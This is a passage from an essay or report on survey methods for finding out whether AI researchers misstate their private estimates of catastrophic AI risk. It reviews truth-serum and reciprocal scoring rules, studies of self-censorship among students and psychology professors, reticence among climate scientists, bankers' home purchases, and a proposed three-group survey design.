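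The assumption most likely to fail is that respondents start with the same expectations about the field and differ only in their own opinions. AI researchers start with different expectations, because an engineer at Anthropic and a professor who has never met anyone from a frontier company have seen very different samples of opinion. Suppose a sceptical researcher has heard enough private conversations to be confident that 30% of his colleagues will say they are worried, and that the average prediction of that figure will be only 15%. He can gain 0.69 points by falsely claiming to be worried, but would lose 0.19 by telling the truth. The rule can thus reward dishonesty when researchers misjudge opinion in their field and some of them know it, which is one of the situations that a survey of AI researchers would be meant to detect.

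*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a later rule called choice-matching, which bases part of each respondent's score on how well the people who chose the same answer predicted everyone's answers. A worried researcher expects other worried researchers to predict best, because they reason from the same evidence as she does, so she has a reason to say she is worried too. This rule also relies on respondents starting with the same expectations.

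### Psychologists and a donation to charity

In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec reported the best-known test of the truth serum on researchers. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 (36%) responded. The survey asked whether respondents had ever engaged in each of ten questionable practices, from leaving some measurements out of a paper to falsifying data. Respondents also estimated what share of other psychologists had done the same, and what share of those would admit it.

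The survey was anonymous, so the team could not pay people according to their scores. Instead it promised to donate to a charity that each respondent chose from a list of five. It told one randomly chosen group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by an algorithm published in the journal *Science*, and gave them a link to the article. It told the control group only that it would make a donation. The table shows six of the ten practices, starting with the one that respondents considered most defensible.

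| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
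| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only two of the ten differences were statistically significant. Admissions of stopping data collection early and of presenting an unexpected finding as predicted each rose by seven or eight percentage points. Admissions of falsifying data nearly tripled, but that increase is based on a few dozen admissions at most.

The team concluded that the incentive had a greater effect on answers about practices that respondents thought harder to defend. An incentive that overcame embarrassment would produce this pattern, but the correlation depends heavily on the figures for falsifying data. Without them, it is weaker and could be due to chance.

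It is also unclear what made people more candid. Respondents did not see the scoring formula and had to take the team's word that dishonesty would reduce the donation. Some may have responded to the request for honesty, or to the suggestion that an algorithm could catch them lying, and the team acknowledges that it could not separate the effect of the request from that of the reward. This may not matter for a practical survey, but the experiment is evidence for telling people that a scoring rule rewards truth, not that people follow the reasoning in the proof.

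A smaller experiment by the same team suggests that the answer format can matter more than the incentive. The team asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to 3.8 practices on average, while those who could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Presumably some people who had done something once did not think that was enough to answer "yes". The four-option format raised admissions by about 60%, whereas the truth serum raised the average admission rate by about a tenth, from 33.0% to 36.6% (excluding falsification).

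The survey estimated that 9% of psychologists had falsified data, though only 1.7% admitted it with the incentive. The team combined the admission rate with two other estimates: respondents' average guess at how many colleagues had falsified data, and the admission rate divided by the share of guilty colleagues whom respondents expected to confess. For example, if 2% confess and respondents expect one guilty colleague in ten to do so, the second estimate is 20%. The two estimates must have averaged about 20% to raise 1.7% to 9%, so most of the figure came from psychologists' opinions of one another.

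### A German survey with different questions

The strongest criticism came from Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), who argue in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* that many of the questions were ambiguous. A careful psychologist who runs dozens of extra checks on her data cannot publish every result, so she might truthfully say that she has failed to report all her measures, even though she has hidden nothing. Respondents may also be reluctant to answer "no" ten times in a row, because people usually assume that their answers to a questionnaire are supposed to vary.

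Their main objection is to the word "prevalence". Nearly everyone has lied at some time, but this doesn't mean nearly everything people say is false. Likewise, the share of psychologists who have ever left out a measure doesn't show how often psychologists do it.

Fiedler and Schwarz therefore reworded seven of the ten questions and surveyed 1,138 members of the German Psychological Association. They asked whether respondents had ever engaged in each practice and, if so, in what share of their published findings. For example, 47% had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but respondents had done so in only about 10% of their findings on average. Similarly, 22% had at least once rounded down a *p* value, a measure of statistical significance, but respondents had done so in only 3.9% of their findings on average.

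These objections weaken the American survey's high totals much more than its experiment. Both groups of American psychologists read the same ambiguous questions, so ambiguity alone would not explain why the group with the incentive admitted more. The difference between "ever" and "how often" also matters when surveying AI researchers. Even if 80% of them have at some time softened their opinion of AI risk for an audience, nine in ten of their public statements could still be accurate.

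Fiedler and Schwarz also found a reason to distrust people's predictions about their colleagues, which the truth serum relies on. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands how common the ten practices were across all hypothesis tests. Those figures should be much lower than the share of scientists who have ever used the practices, but the students' average estimates almost matched the share of American psychologists who said they had ever used each one. Fiedler and Schwarz suspect that people answer such questions from a rough sense of how plausible a practice sounds. If AI researchers predict their colleagues' answers the same way, the truth serum will reward them for disagreeing with a stereotype.

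### Paying people to predict another group

While the truth serum is meant to encourage people to reveal what they already think, reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and their co-authors developed, is meant to encourage them to think harder. The organisers divide forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate with each other, and pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that this could work because, if each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to settle on.

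Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on questions whose answers they would soon know, such as the price of oil and the number of Covid cases in New York on 30 June. They analysed forecasts from 1,284 people recruited online and randomly divided into three groups. In one group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the team gave out the prizes by lottery.

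The team measured each person's errors on a scale where lower numbers are better. The median was −0.53 for those competing to match real outcomes, −0.52 for those competing to match the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values that each person thought possible, those competing to match real outcomes did slightly better. The experiment is good evidence that people take more care when they expect to be compared with careful forecasters. But forecasting the oil price carries no social risk, so the experiment doesn't show that people would be candid about extinction.

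In a second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted American deaths from Covid under 13 possible policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But in August 2020 their combined median forecast was about 280,000 deaths for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021. Almost 379,000 Americans died of Covid in 2020, and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Two groups can agree closely and both be wrong, particularly if they read the same sources.

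After that contest, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. On average, these seven put the difference at only 15%. But they had little reason to expect the other team to disagree with them on this subject.

### The danger of rewarding conformity

A simple version of the model in Karger and colleagues shows what could go wrong. Let *t* be a forecaster's own best estimate, *m* the figure she expects from the others, *a* the importance she gives to being right, and *b* the size of the prize for matching the others. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she chooses the forecast *f* that gives the smallest total of

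a(f − t)² + b(f − m)²,

which is f = (at + bm)/(a + b). In the model, everyone receives unbiased evidence and knows that the others do too. She therefore expects the others to agree with her on average, so *m* equals *t* and she reports what she believes.

People know that others disagree with them about AI risk. Suppose a researcher believes the risk is 20% and expects the other group to say 4%, and that *b* is three times *a*. She will report (20 + 3 × 4)/4 = 8%. If the organisers triple the prize to encourage more careful work, she will report 5.6%. *Reciprocal Scoring* answers this objection by saying that people will not expect bias from forecasters with strong records, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

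The method also gives people a reason to ignore private information. If a company researcher has seen an alarming test result that the other group has not, she will earn more by leaving it out of her forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team could find an obscure article this way, but not a result that a company keeps secret.

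Forecasters might also settle on a number that takes no work to find, such as the 5% median from the AI Impacts surveys. If everyone expects everyone else to enter it, they can all win without considering the evidence. Organisers can reduce this risk by recruiting people known for their diligence and making them explain their reasoning. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for such long-range questions, though they allow that the gains in knowledge may be modest. Reciprocal scoring is probably most useful for getting forecasters to study a question carefully, and least useful for finding out which of them privately disagree with the consensus.

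### A vote share reported as a probability

A 2025 dispute about the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes more than 300 experts, showed how easily a prediction about other experts can be mistaken for a forecast about the world. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

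Critics on an online forum pointed out that these are different quantities. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 90% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if it happened, and 10% would choose it even if it didn't. She should then expect 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26% of the panel to choose it. The institute penalised the square of her error, so 26% is her best answer. If it had penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would have been 10%, the result she thinks most likely. The same belief could therefore lead her to enter 10%, 20% or 26%, depending on the scoring rule and whether she understood the question.

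At least one panel member, a superforecaster, admitted that he had misread the question and given a probability. The institute defended asking about the panel, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about how rapid progress has been, but it will be able to count the panel's votes and score the predictions. It nevertheless corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

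The corrected report accurately describes what the institute asked, but nobody can tell how many experts answered a different question. The error affected one of 18 questions, and the critic who explained it most fully did not think it invalidated the rest. He suggested asking each expert for their own probability, which would show what they think, as well as a prediction about the panel, which the institute could score.

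### Why a prize does not remove the fear of exposure

Reciprocal scoring and the truth serum both give respondents a reason to answer carefully, and the truth serum can also give them a reason to be candid. Neither hides a respondent's answers. A respondent in reciprocal scoring can at least claim that her figure describes other people's opinions, but for the same reason it is poor evidence of her own.

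With the truth serum, a respondent has to state her own view, and the reward may be far too small to outweigh the danger. Suppose an engineer would lose $500,000 in shares if her employer saw her answer, and she thinks the chance of a leak is one in 1,000. Her expected loss from answering honestly is then $500. In the earlier example, a worried researcher expected to score 0.30 points more by telling the truth than by lying, so the engineer would have to be paid almost $1,700 per point to make honesty worthwhile.

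To pay a researcher for a truthful answer, the survey team would need a record linking her answer to her name or bank account, which would make a leak more damaging. The American survey of psychologists avoided this by giving the money to charity, but then respondents' only reward for honesty was a slightly larger donation to a cause they liked.

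## Public answers, private answers and private conduct in other fields

A survey team can also look for concealment by asking everyone an identically worded question but telling a random half that other people will see their answers. This doesn't require disguising the question or paying for honesty. If the two halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from expecting an audience. Nobody seems to have tried this on AI researchers, but an economist has tried it on students.

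### Students answering for an audience

*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) surveyed 1,699 undergraduates at two University of California campuses in three rounds between 2019 and 2023. Students rated their agreement from 0 to 10 with statements on contested subjects, such as removing statues of Confederate leaders or paying reparations for slavery. One randomly chosen group read that about 200 other students would see their individual answers, and in the last round these students also saw their own first and last names on the screen. The other group read that nobody, including the research team, would connect their answers to them.

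On all eight contested statements that appeared in every round, students with an audience moved towards the view that was more acceptable on campus. The gaps ranged from 0.11 points (deporting illegal immigrants) to 0.33 points (whether racial microaggressions are an important problem) on the ten-point scale, and averaged about 0.2. Most of the gaps could individually be due to chance, but together they are fairly convincing, especially since an audience made almost no difference to answers on dull subjects such as abolishing the one-cent coin.

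The gap also shrank as more data came in. Braghieri found an average shift of 0.24 standard deviations among the 320 students in the first round, but the average across all three rounds was roughly half that.

Although the shift was small, the public answers revealed 30% to 50% less than the private ones about other facts, such as a student's politics, according to Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*. For example, before the students learned who would see their answers, they decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to Athlete Ally, a group that campaigns for transgender women to compete in women's sports. Someone who saw only the answers about transgender athletes from one randomly chosen donor and one randomly chosen non-donor could try to tell which student had donated. Braghieri's figures for the last round imply that she would be right 83% of the time with private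 answers and 73% of the time with public ones, compared with 50% by guessing.

Braghieri's model explains how a small average shift can destroy so much information. A student whose private view is π chooses the statement *x* that gives the highest value of

ς · e · E(π | x) − c(x, π).

Here E(π | x) is the view that listeners will attribute to her after hearing *x*, on a scale where higher numbers earn more approval. The term *e* measures how much the setting puts her image at stake, ς measures how much she personally cares about her image, and *c* is the discomfort of misstating her view. Kuran's model has a similar trade-off between reputation and integrity, but in this model listeners know that people adjust their answers to win approval and try to correct for this.

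How well a reader can correct for the gap between public and private answers depends on how much that gap varies from person to person. Suppose every researcher halves her estimate of catastrophic risk when she talks to a reporter. A reader who knows this can double the published figure to get her private estimate. But if only half of them do it, a published 5% could mean either 5% or 10%, and the reader cannot tell which. So even a perfect measurement of the average gap among AI researchers would not show what any one of them believes.

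The students differed in this way, with Independents and Republicans shifting their answers more than Democrats did. In the first round, the gap in opinion between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public. Part of the reason could be that many Democrats already held the approved view and had little room to move, but Braghieri checked this and found it unlikely to be the whole explanation.

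Another 656 students tried to work out their peers' private views from the public answers. Orlando reports that they tended to take those answers at face value if nothing had drawn their attention to social pressure. But when the San Diego students had to predict the private averages from the public answers, they overestimated how much their peers had altered their answers in public. An earlier group in Santa Barbara, who had seen two worked examples, did not make this mistake. People who read Coxon's claim that executives soften their fears for the press could easily overcorrect in the same way.

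Misrepresentation looks far more common when people are asked whether they have ever done it. KSL's *Do college students misrepresent their political views?* reports that two researchers interviewed 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, and that 88% said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. Like the figures on psychologists' questionable research practices, this measures how many people have ever done something, not how often they do it. It is compatible with an average gap of 0.2 points, which would arise if only one student in ten shaded their answer to a given statement by two points.

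The gap between public and private behaviour also depends on what people think others believe. In his dissertation, Fiorin describes an experiment that offered participants a bonus for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Participants were much less likely to accept if they expected the surveyor to see their decision. This difference disappeared when they came to think Donald Trump was popular, either because the experimenters told them so or because he had just won the presidency. If AI researchers were understating their worry in 2021, the public statements of 2026 may have closed the gap without changing anyone's private estimate.

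Braghieri's students had little at stake beyond the opinion of 200 fellow students. A company engineer who speaks to a newspaper could lose her job, so her public answers may differ more from her private ones. His method also compares two groups of similar people, so it can estimate the average gap between public and private answers but can't identify which individuals answer differently in public.

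### Professors who keep quiet

Academics' own accounts of self-censorship are more common than experiments on it. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, interviewed 41 scholars about which conclusions were taboo in their field, and chose ten. Most concerned sex, race or politics; one was that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors at 133 universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least some of it.

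The professors rated how confident they were that each conclusion was true, and how reluctant they would be to share their view if the subject came up in a professional setting, such as a conference. Average reluctance was about 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. For nine of the ten conclusions, those who believed it were more reluctant to speak than those who did not. This would make those conclusions seem less widely accepted than they are. For example, if half of all professors accept a conclusion, but only 40% of that half are willing to speak compared with 60% of the rest, then 40% of those who speak will support it.

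The tenth conclusion, that universities discriminate against Black people, showed the opposite pattern, with the professors who doubted it more reluctant to share their views. Comparing belief with reluctance can therefore show which side of a question people feel less safe voicing, without researchers having to assume the answer in advance. A survey of AI researchers could usefully check whether people with higher estimates of catastrophic risk are more reluctant to share them in universities and less reluctant in the AI safety community.

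Professors who probably had tenure were about as reluctant as the rest, with averages of 40.0 and 40.6. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because tenure doesn't protect professors from what they fear most. On a scale from 0 to 100, professors put their risk of being attacked on social media at 64 and of being ostracized by peers at 55, but their risk of being fired at only 18. This weakens the prediction that academics without permanent posts would hide their views on AI most. If ridicule is the main deterrent, famous professors may be as guarded as doctoral students.

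These fears may be exaggerated. The professors' support for ostracizing a scholar who offered a genetic or evolutionary explanation of sex or race differences in success averaged 15 out of 100, and their support for shaming the scholar on social media averaged 11. But a few people are enough to mount an attack online, and respondents may have understated their own willingness to join one. The fears also have some basis. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) cites a national survey in which 4% to 11% of American faculty had faced discipline, or threats of it, over their teaching or research.

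The psychology survey measured how reluctant professors said they would feel to share their views. Clark and colleagues did not look at what any of them had said in public. A reluctant professor may still speak, or may stay silent rather than state something she disbelieves. This matters for AI because researchers who stay silent leave the public record incomplete but do not add false estimates to it. The team also warned that some respondents may have been guarded even in an anonymous online survey, and suggested handing out unmarked paper questionnaires at conferences and collecting them in sealed envelopes.

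### Climate scientists and the fear of crying wolf

Climate scientists resemble AI researchers more closely, because they too warn of dangers that lie mostly in the future, and critics accuse them of exaggerating to win attention and funding. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists are instead biased toward understating the danger. Science values restraint, so scientists require stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. The team calls this "erring on the side of least drama".

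Much of their evidence comes from comparing old forecasts with what happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank much faster than the models had projected, and the panel's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

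The record is less one-sided on other measures. The panel's first report, in 1990, overestimated warming and sea-level rise, and the next three reports' temperature forecasts were about right. Science Feedback quotes Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, who rejects the claim that scientists badly underestimated climate change and says their projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

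To show reticence, a historian would need to find scientists who privately expected more than they published. Even a consistent record of low forecasts would not be enough, because a scientist who forecasts 2 millimetres and sees 3.3 may have sincerely expected 2.

Brysse and colleagues' interviews offer some evidence of this. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". He attributed this to the danger of crying wolf too often. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two of the panel's reports, thought every report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. Both were well placed to know, but these are general impressions, and checking them would require private estimates that scientists wrote down at the time.

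Experience gave scientists reason to fear raising a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of wanting to create panic, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". AI researchers who name an early date for catastrophe run the same risk, while those who wrongly dismiss the danger may never be held accountable.

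Group decisions can produce a cautious figure even when nobody is afraid to give a higher one. In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The panel disclosed that it had left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because its models could not predict them reliably. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Several scientists on the panel defended the omission as the best judgement possible at the time, but readers who saw only the headline range would still have underestimated how worried some experts were. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the bias towards undramatic conclusions is stronger in groups than in individuals. This is a reason to distrust consensus statements as a guide to AI researchers' private estimates too.

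Journalists have since asked the panel's authors for their own expectations. In 2021 the journal *Nature* sent an anonymous survey to 233 people who wrote the panel's latest report on climate science. Of the 92 who replied, 60% expected the world to warm by at least 3°C by 2100. In 2024 the *Guardian* contacted 843 senior authors and editors, and 77% of the 380 who replied expected at least 2.5°C. These answers are well above the governments' target of 1.5°C, and could be read as private beliefs that a cautious public report left out.

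But the panel estimates how much warming would follow from each of several emissions paths without saying how likely each path is, so it never published a competing forecast. An author who expects 3°C may accept every figure in the report and doubt only that governments will cut emissions. Several scientists also let the *Guardian* quote their pessimism under their own names, which suggests they were not hiding it.

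None of these studies compares what the same people say in public and in private about the same quantity. Braghieri came closest, by comparing randomly assigned groups. The psychologists described their own reluctance, and the climate surveys collected confidential forecasts but had no public ones to compare them with. Such a comparison would be fairly easy for AI researchers, because many have published a numerical estimate.

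### What bankers did with their own homes

People's conduct can be evidence of their beliefs when nobody trusts their words. After the American housing market collapsed, many people suspected that bankers had known the mortgages they were selling would fail, and had kept quiet because their bonuses depended on the sales. Asking the bankers afterwards would have settled little, since admitting it could have exposed them to lawsuits. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) instead examined whether the bankers had bought and sold their own homes as though they expected a crash.

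The economists took 400 names from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the bundling of loans such as mortgages for sale to investors. Most were middle managers, close enough to the market to see its problems. Public records showed which homes these people had bought and sold. A manager who foresaw the crash could have sold a home near the peak and rented, or moved somewhere cheaper. Even one who was only uneasy could have put off buying a second home or a bigger one.

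These purchases mean little without a comparison, because many well-paid people bought property during the boom. The economists traced the homes of two other groups of 400: stock analysts who covered large companies outside housebuilding, and lawyers who did not specialise in property. Both groups were well paid, but neither had the managers' inside knowledge of mortgages. If the managers knew something the other groups did not, they should have bought less or sold more than those groups between 2004 and 2006.

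The managers did neither. They were more eager than the comparison groups to buy second homes and trade up to more expensive ones, and their homes proved worse investments. The pattern was stronger in southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. The managers seem to have believed in the market they were selling to others, which is strong evidence against the theory that they expected a crash and concealed it.

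The study does not show that everyone in the industry was unaware of the risks. Chief executives may have known more than middle managers, and a manager could have known that particular loans were bad without expecting house prices to fall across the country. Some may also have seen the bubble but expected it to last a few more years, and a family that needs another bedroom may buy a home at a bad time. But these reasons for buying also apply to analysts and lawyers, so they do not explain why the managers bought more.

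As in other fields, AI insiders may have strong motives to hide a belief without actually holding it. There should be evidence that company researchers' private beliefs differ from their public ones before anyone asks why they are concealing their fear, or their lack of it.

### Checking words against deeds

Conduct can also show how informative a public statement is. In *Virtue Signals*, Angeli and Lowe tested whether academics who tweeted about racial justice behaved differently when doing so required some sacrifice. On the whole they did. They were more likely to favour minority students in an experiment, and they worked with more Black co-authors. But after the murder of George Floyd, when many more people were tweeting about the subject, the tweets became almost completely uninformative about behaviour.

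Public worry about AI could stop being evidence of private worry in the same way. A researcher who warned of extinction when few colleagues did was probably worried. By the autumn of 2026, when staff at several frontier AI companies had spoken out, a similar post may have been weaker evidence of its author's private views. A study could test this by comparing what early and late speakers did afterwards, such as whether they moved to safety work or turned down projects they had called dangerous.

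### Why AI researchers' choices are harder to read

The study of bankers worked because the same act was much more likely under one belief than the other. Suppose that 2% of managers who foresaw a crash would buy a second home in a given year, and 6% of those who did not. A purchase would then cut the odds that the buyer foresaw the crash by two-thirds.

Suppose an AI researcher stops paying into her pension. She may think that she will not live to retire, that AI will make everyone rich, or that her shares in an AI company have already made her rich. If 30% of researchers who expect a catastrophe stop saving, and 25% of those who don't expect one also stop, her decision multiplies the odds that she expects a catastrophe by only 1.2. An observer who had put the probability that she expects one at 20% should raise it to 23%.

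Most of the choices that outsiders might notice are ambiguous in this way.

| Choice | If she expects a catastrophe | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Stops saving | She may not live to spend the money | She expects AI to make her rich |
| Saves more | She wants money to fund safety work | She fears that AI will take her job |
| Sells company shares | She wants to enjoy the money soon | She thinks the price is too high |
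| Keeps company shares | She wants a say in how the company behaves | She expects the price to rise |
| Leaves a frontier AI company | She thinks the work is dangerous | She has a better offer |
| Joins a frontier AI company | She hopes to make its models safer | She likes the work and the pay |

Job moves are the clearest example of how conduct can be misread. Coxon left Anthropic because he thought the AI race was reckless, while Carlsmith left a funder of AI safety work to join Anthropic. An observer who took departures as a sign of worry and arrivals as a sign of confidence would probably misread many people like Carlsmith.

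Share sales look like more promising evidence now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, but they are also hard to interpret. Employees of newly listed companies usually have to wait some months before they can sell. After that, a financial adviser would ordinarily tell an engineer with most of her savings in one company to sell some of her shares, whatever she thinks about extinction. Keeping the shares is no clearer a sign of her beliefs. A catastrophe would make both the shares and the cash worthless, so she would gain nothing by selling unless she planned to spend the money first.

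The most important difference from the housing crash is that selling assets offers no protection against human extinction. A banker who saw the crash coming could protect himself by selling his house, so when bankers failed to act, that was good evidence that they did not expect a crash. An AI researcher who carries on as normal may expect extinction but have no useful way to prepare for it.

Moderate fears of extinction would hardly affect a researcher's finances. If she puts the chance of extinction before she retires at 10%, there is still a 90% chance that she will need her pension. Many people's savings differ by far more than 10% for reasons unrelated to AI. Financial conduct might reveal a researcher who privately believes extinction is almost certain, but it would rarely distinguish someone who puts the chance at 1% from someone who puts it at 10%, where much of the disagreement lies.

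A loan that is repaid only if humanity survives does not solve the problem either. Suppose a researcher can borrow $1,000 today and repay $3,000 in ten years. Someone who expects extinction before then should accept. But the interest is only about 12% a year, so someone who expects to be rich in ten years, or who has credit card debt today, might accept too.

A private donation to work on preventing AI catastrophe would be better evidence of fear, because a person who expects AI to make everyone rich has little reason to give. If academics who dismissed the risk in public gave privately to such work more often than similar colleagues in other fields, that would suggest they were hiding their concern. The donations would have to be private, since a visible gift can also earn approval in the AI safety community. The test would miss anyone who fears a catastrophe but doubts that money can prevent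 it.

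## A survey design for AI researchers

No single method can show how far AI researchers misstate their views on catastrophic risk, because each method measures a different gap and has its own typical error. The table compares the main options. Its 95% margins of error assume that 2,778 people respond, as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and that 40% of them hold the view in question.

| Method | What it hides, and from whom | Gap it measures | Main false signal | Margin, in points | Suits |
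|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential direct question | Names, from everyone but the survey team | None on its own | Worried or unworried people not replying | 2 | All three groups |
| Named and confidential answers compared | Nothing, for those named | Between public statement and confidential answer | Refusals to be named | 4 | Academics and the safety community; risky for company staff |
| List experiment | Each answer, from everyone, except at extreme counts | Between confidential answer and belief | Undercounting on the longer list | 7 | Academics, in very large samples |
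| Crosswise model | Each answer, from everyone | Between confidential answer and belief | Careless answers, which pull results towards 50% | 4 | Academics; company staff if pooled across companies |
| Bayesian truth serum | Nothing | Between confidential answer and belief | Rewards for exploiting colleagues' misjudgements | 2 | Academics with little to fear |
| Guesses about colleagues | Respondents' own views, in part | Between colleagues' answers and what people expect them to be | Projection | 1 | All three groups |
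| Conduct | Nothing | Between words and deeds | Other motives for the same act | Unknown | Few people, and only for extreme beliefs |

The margin of error for named answers applies to the difference between two halves of the sample. The margin for guesses assumes the guesses have a standard deviation of 25 points.

The closest precedent is a large survey of academics by Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2022), reported in *Handle with Care*, which used a list experiment and the crosswise model to ask about self-plagiarism and data manipulation. The results gave them so little confidence in either method that they advise researchers to avoid both or, at best, use them with care. Wolter and Diekmann point out in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* that such methods can count innocent people as guilty, so a higher estimate is not necessarily more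 accurate.

A survey of AI researchers should therefore rely mainly on direct questions, and compare the answers people give in confidence with those they give under their own names. It should use the crosswise model only to check whether the confidential answers are candid. The crosswise model suits this better than a list experiment because it is more precise and because the survey team can estimate its most common error with one extra question.

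### Two lists and three versions of a question

The team would draw academics and company staff from separate lists and analyse them separately, since they may face opposite pressures. The academic list could consist of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, the group AI Impacts surveyed, minus those who work in industry. Frontier AI companies don't publish lists of their researchers, so the team would have to build one from the author lists of company papers and from professional networking sites. This would miss engineers who never publish. The companies' staff directories would be more complete, but using them would involve the employers in the survey.

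An independent body with no stake in AI, such as a university survey centre, would send the invitations and hold the data. Every respondent would see the same two statements:

- I think there is at least a 1% chance (1 in 100) that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species within 100 years.
- I think there is at least a 10% chance (1 in 10) of the same outcome.

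The questions stay close to AI Impacts' wording so that readers can compare the results. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability its respondents gave was for literal extinction. It also tested its questions on people who talked aloud as they answered. The same method would be a good way to find out what researchers take "disempowerment" to mean.

The survey centre would randomly assign each person to one of three groups. The confidential group would agree or disagree with each statement, knowing that the centre will publish only totals. The named group would do the same after reading that the centre will publish their answers online under their names. In the crosswise group, each respondent would say only whether her answers to the statement and to a question about a birthday are the same or different.

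Each crosswise question needs a different person's birthday. Suppose a respondent used her mother's birthday for both statements and answered "same" to one and "different" to the other. She must then agree with exactly one of the statements, which is consistent only if she puts the chance between 1% and 10%, so anyone who saw her answers would know that she does. Because a parent's birthday may be easy to find online, the respondent should also choose a friend or relative herself and not say whom. She should choose before she sees which months the question names.

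The survey would need a third list for the AI safety community, and a statement with a higher figure, such as 25%. Respondents in that community who answer under their own names should expect their colleagues to read the answers.

### Why thresholds are needed

The crosswise model can hide a yes-or-no answer but not a typed number. If one group typed probabilities while another answered crosswise questions, the difference in format alone could produce a gap between their results. Thresholds let all three groups respond to the same statements.

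Using two thresholds, 1% and 10%, reveals more than using one. If a professor believes the chance is 3% but tells reporters it is practically zero, only the 1% statement can pick up the difference. If an engineer believes 20% but says 5%, only the 10% statement can. Two thresholds can also detect people moving towards a respectable middle in public. Suppose that 75% of the confidential group agree with the 1% statement and 40% with the 10% statement, while the figures for the named group are 85% and 30%. That would mean some sceptics raise their estimates in public and some worried people lower theirs. A comparison of averages could miss this because the two changes might cancel out.

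People tend to choose round numbers, so "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" could produce very different results. The wording therefore needs to be the same for every group. Katja Grace suspects that tiny fractions of a percent would have better represented the views of many people who entered 0% or 1% in the AI Impacts surveys, so the "1 in 100" in brackets should help at the lower threshold.

The statements would miss the difference between a researcher's private belief of 40% and public answer of 15%, because both figures fall on the same side of each threshold. To detect such differences, the survey could also ask the confidential and named groups to type a probability after responding to the statements. A random half of each group would give a percentage, and the other half would answer in the form "1 in X". This would also test whether the "1 in X" format lowers estimates among AI researchers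 as much as it did among college graduates.

### What each comparison isolates

Because people are assigned to groups at random, the groups should hold similar beliefs. If 40% of the confidential group and 30% of the named group agree with the 10% statement, the ten-point difference is due to chance or to the prospect of publication. If 48% of the crosswise group agree, the extra eight points could mean that some people hid their worry even in confidence, or that some answered carelessly.

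The centre would have to actually publish the named answers. Braghieri led students in the public group to doubt that their answers would be confidential, but removed their names before showing the answers to other students. Doing this to AI researchers would be a mistake, because they would soon notice that the promised website had not appeared and would have good reason to distrust the next survey's promise of confidentiality.

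Some researchers will refuse to be named. About 12% of Braghieri's first group of students dropped out after assignment, and publication made no difference to that rate, but researchers have more to lose than students. Morales and Samahita point out that people would sometimes rather express no view than one they don't hold. Other researchers will readily agree to be named. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has publicly put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.

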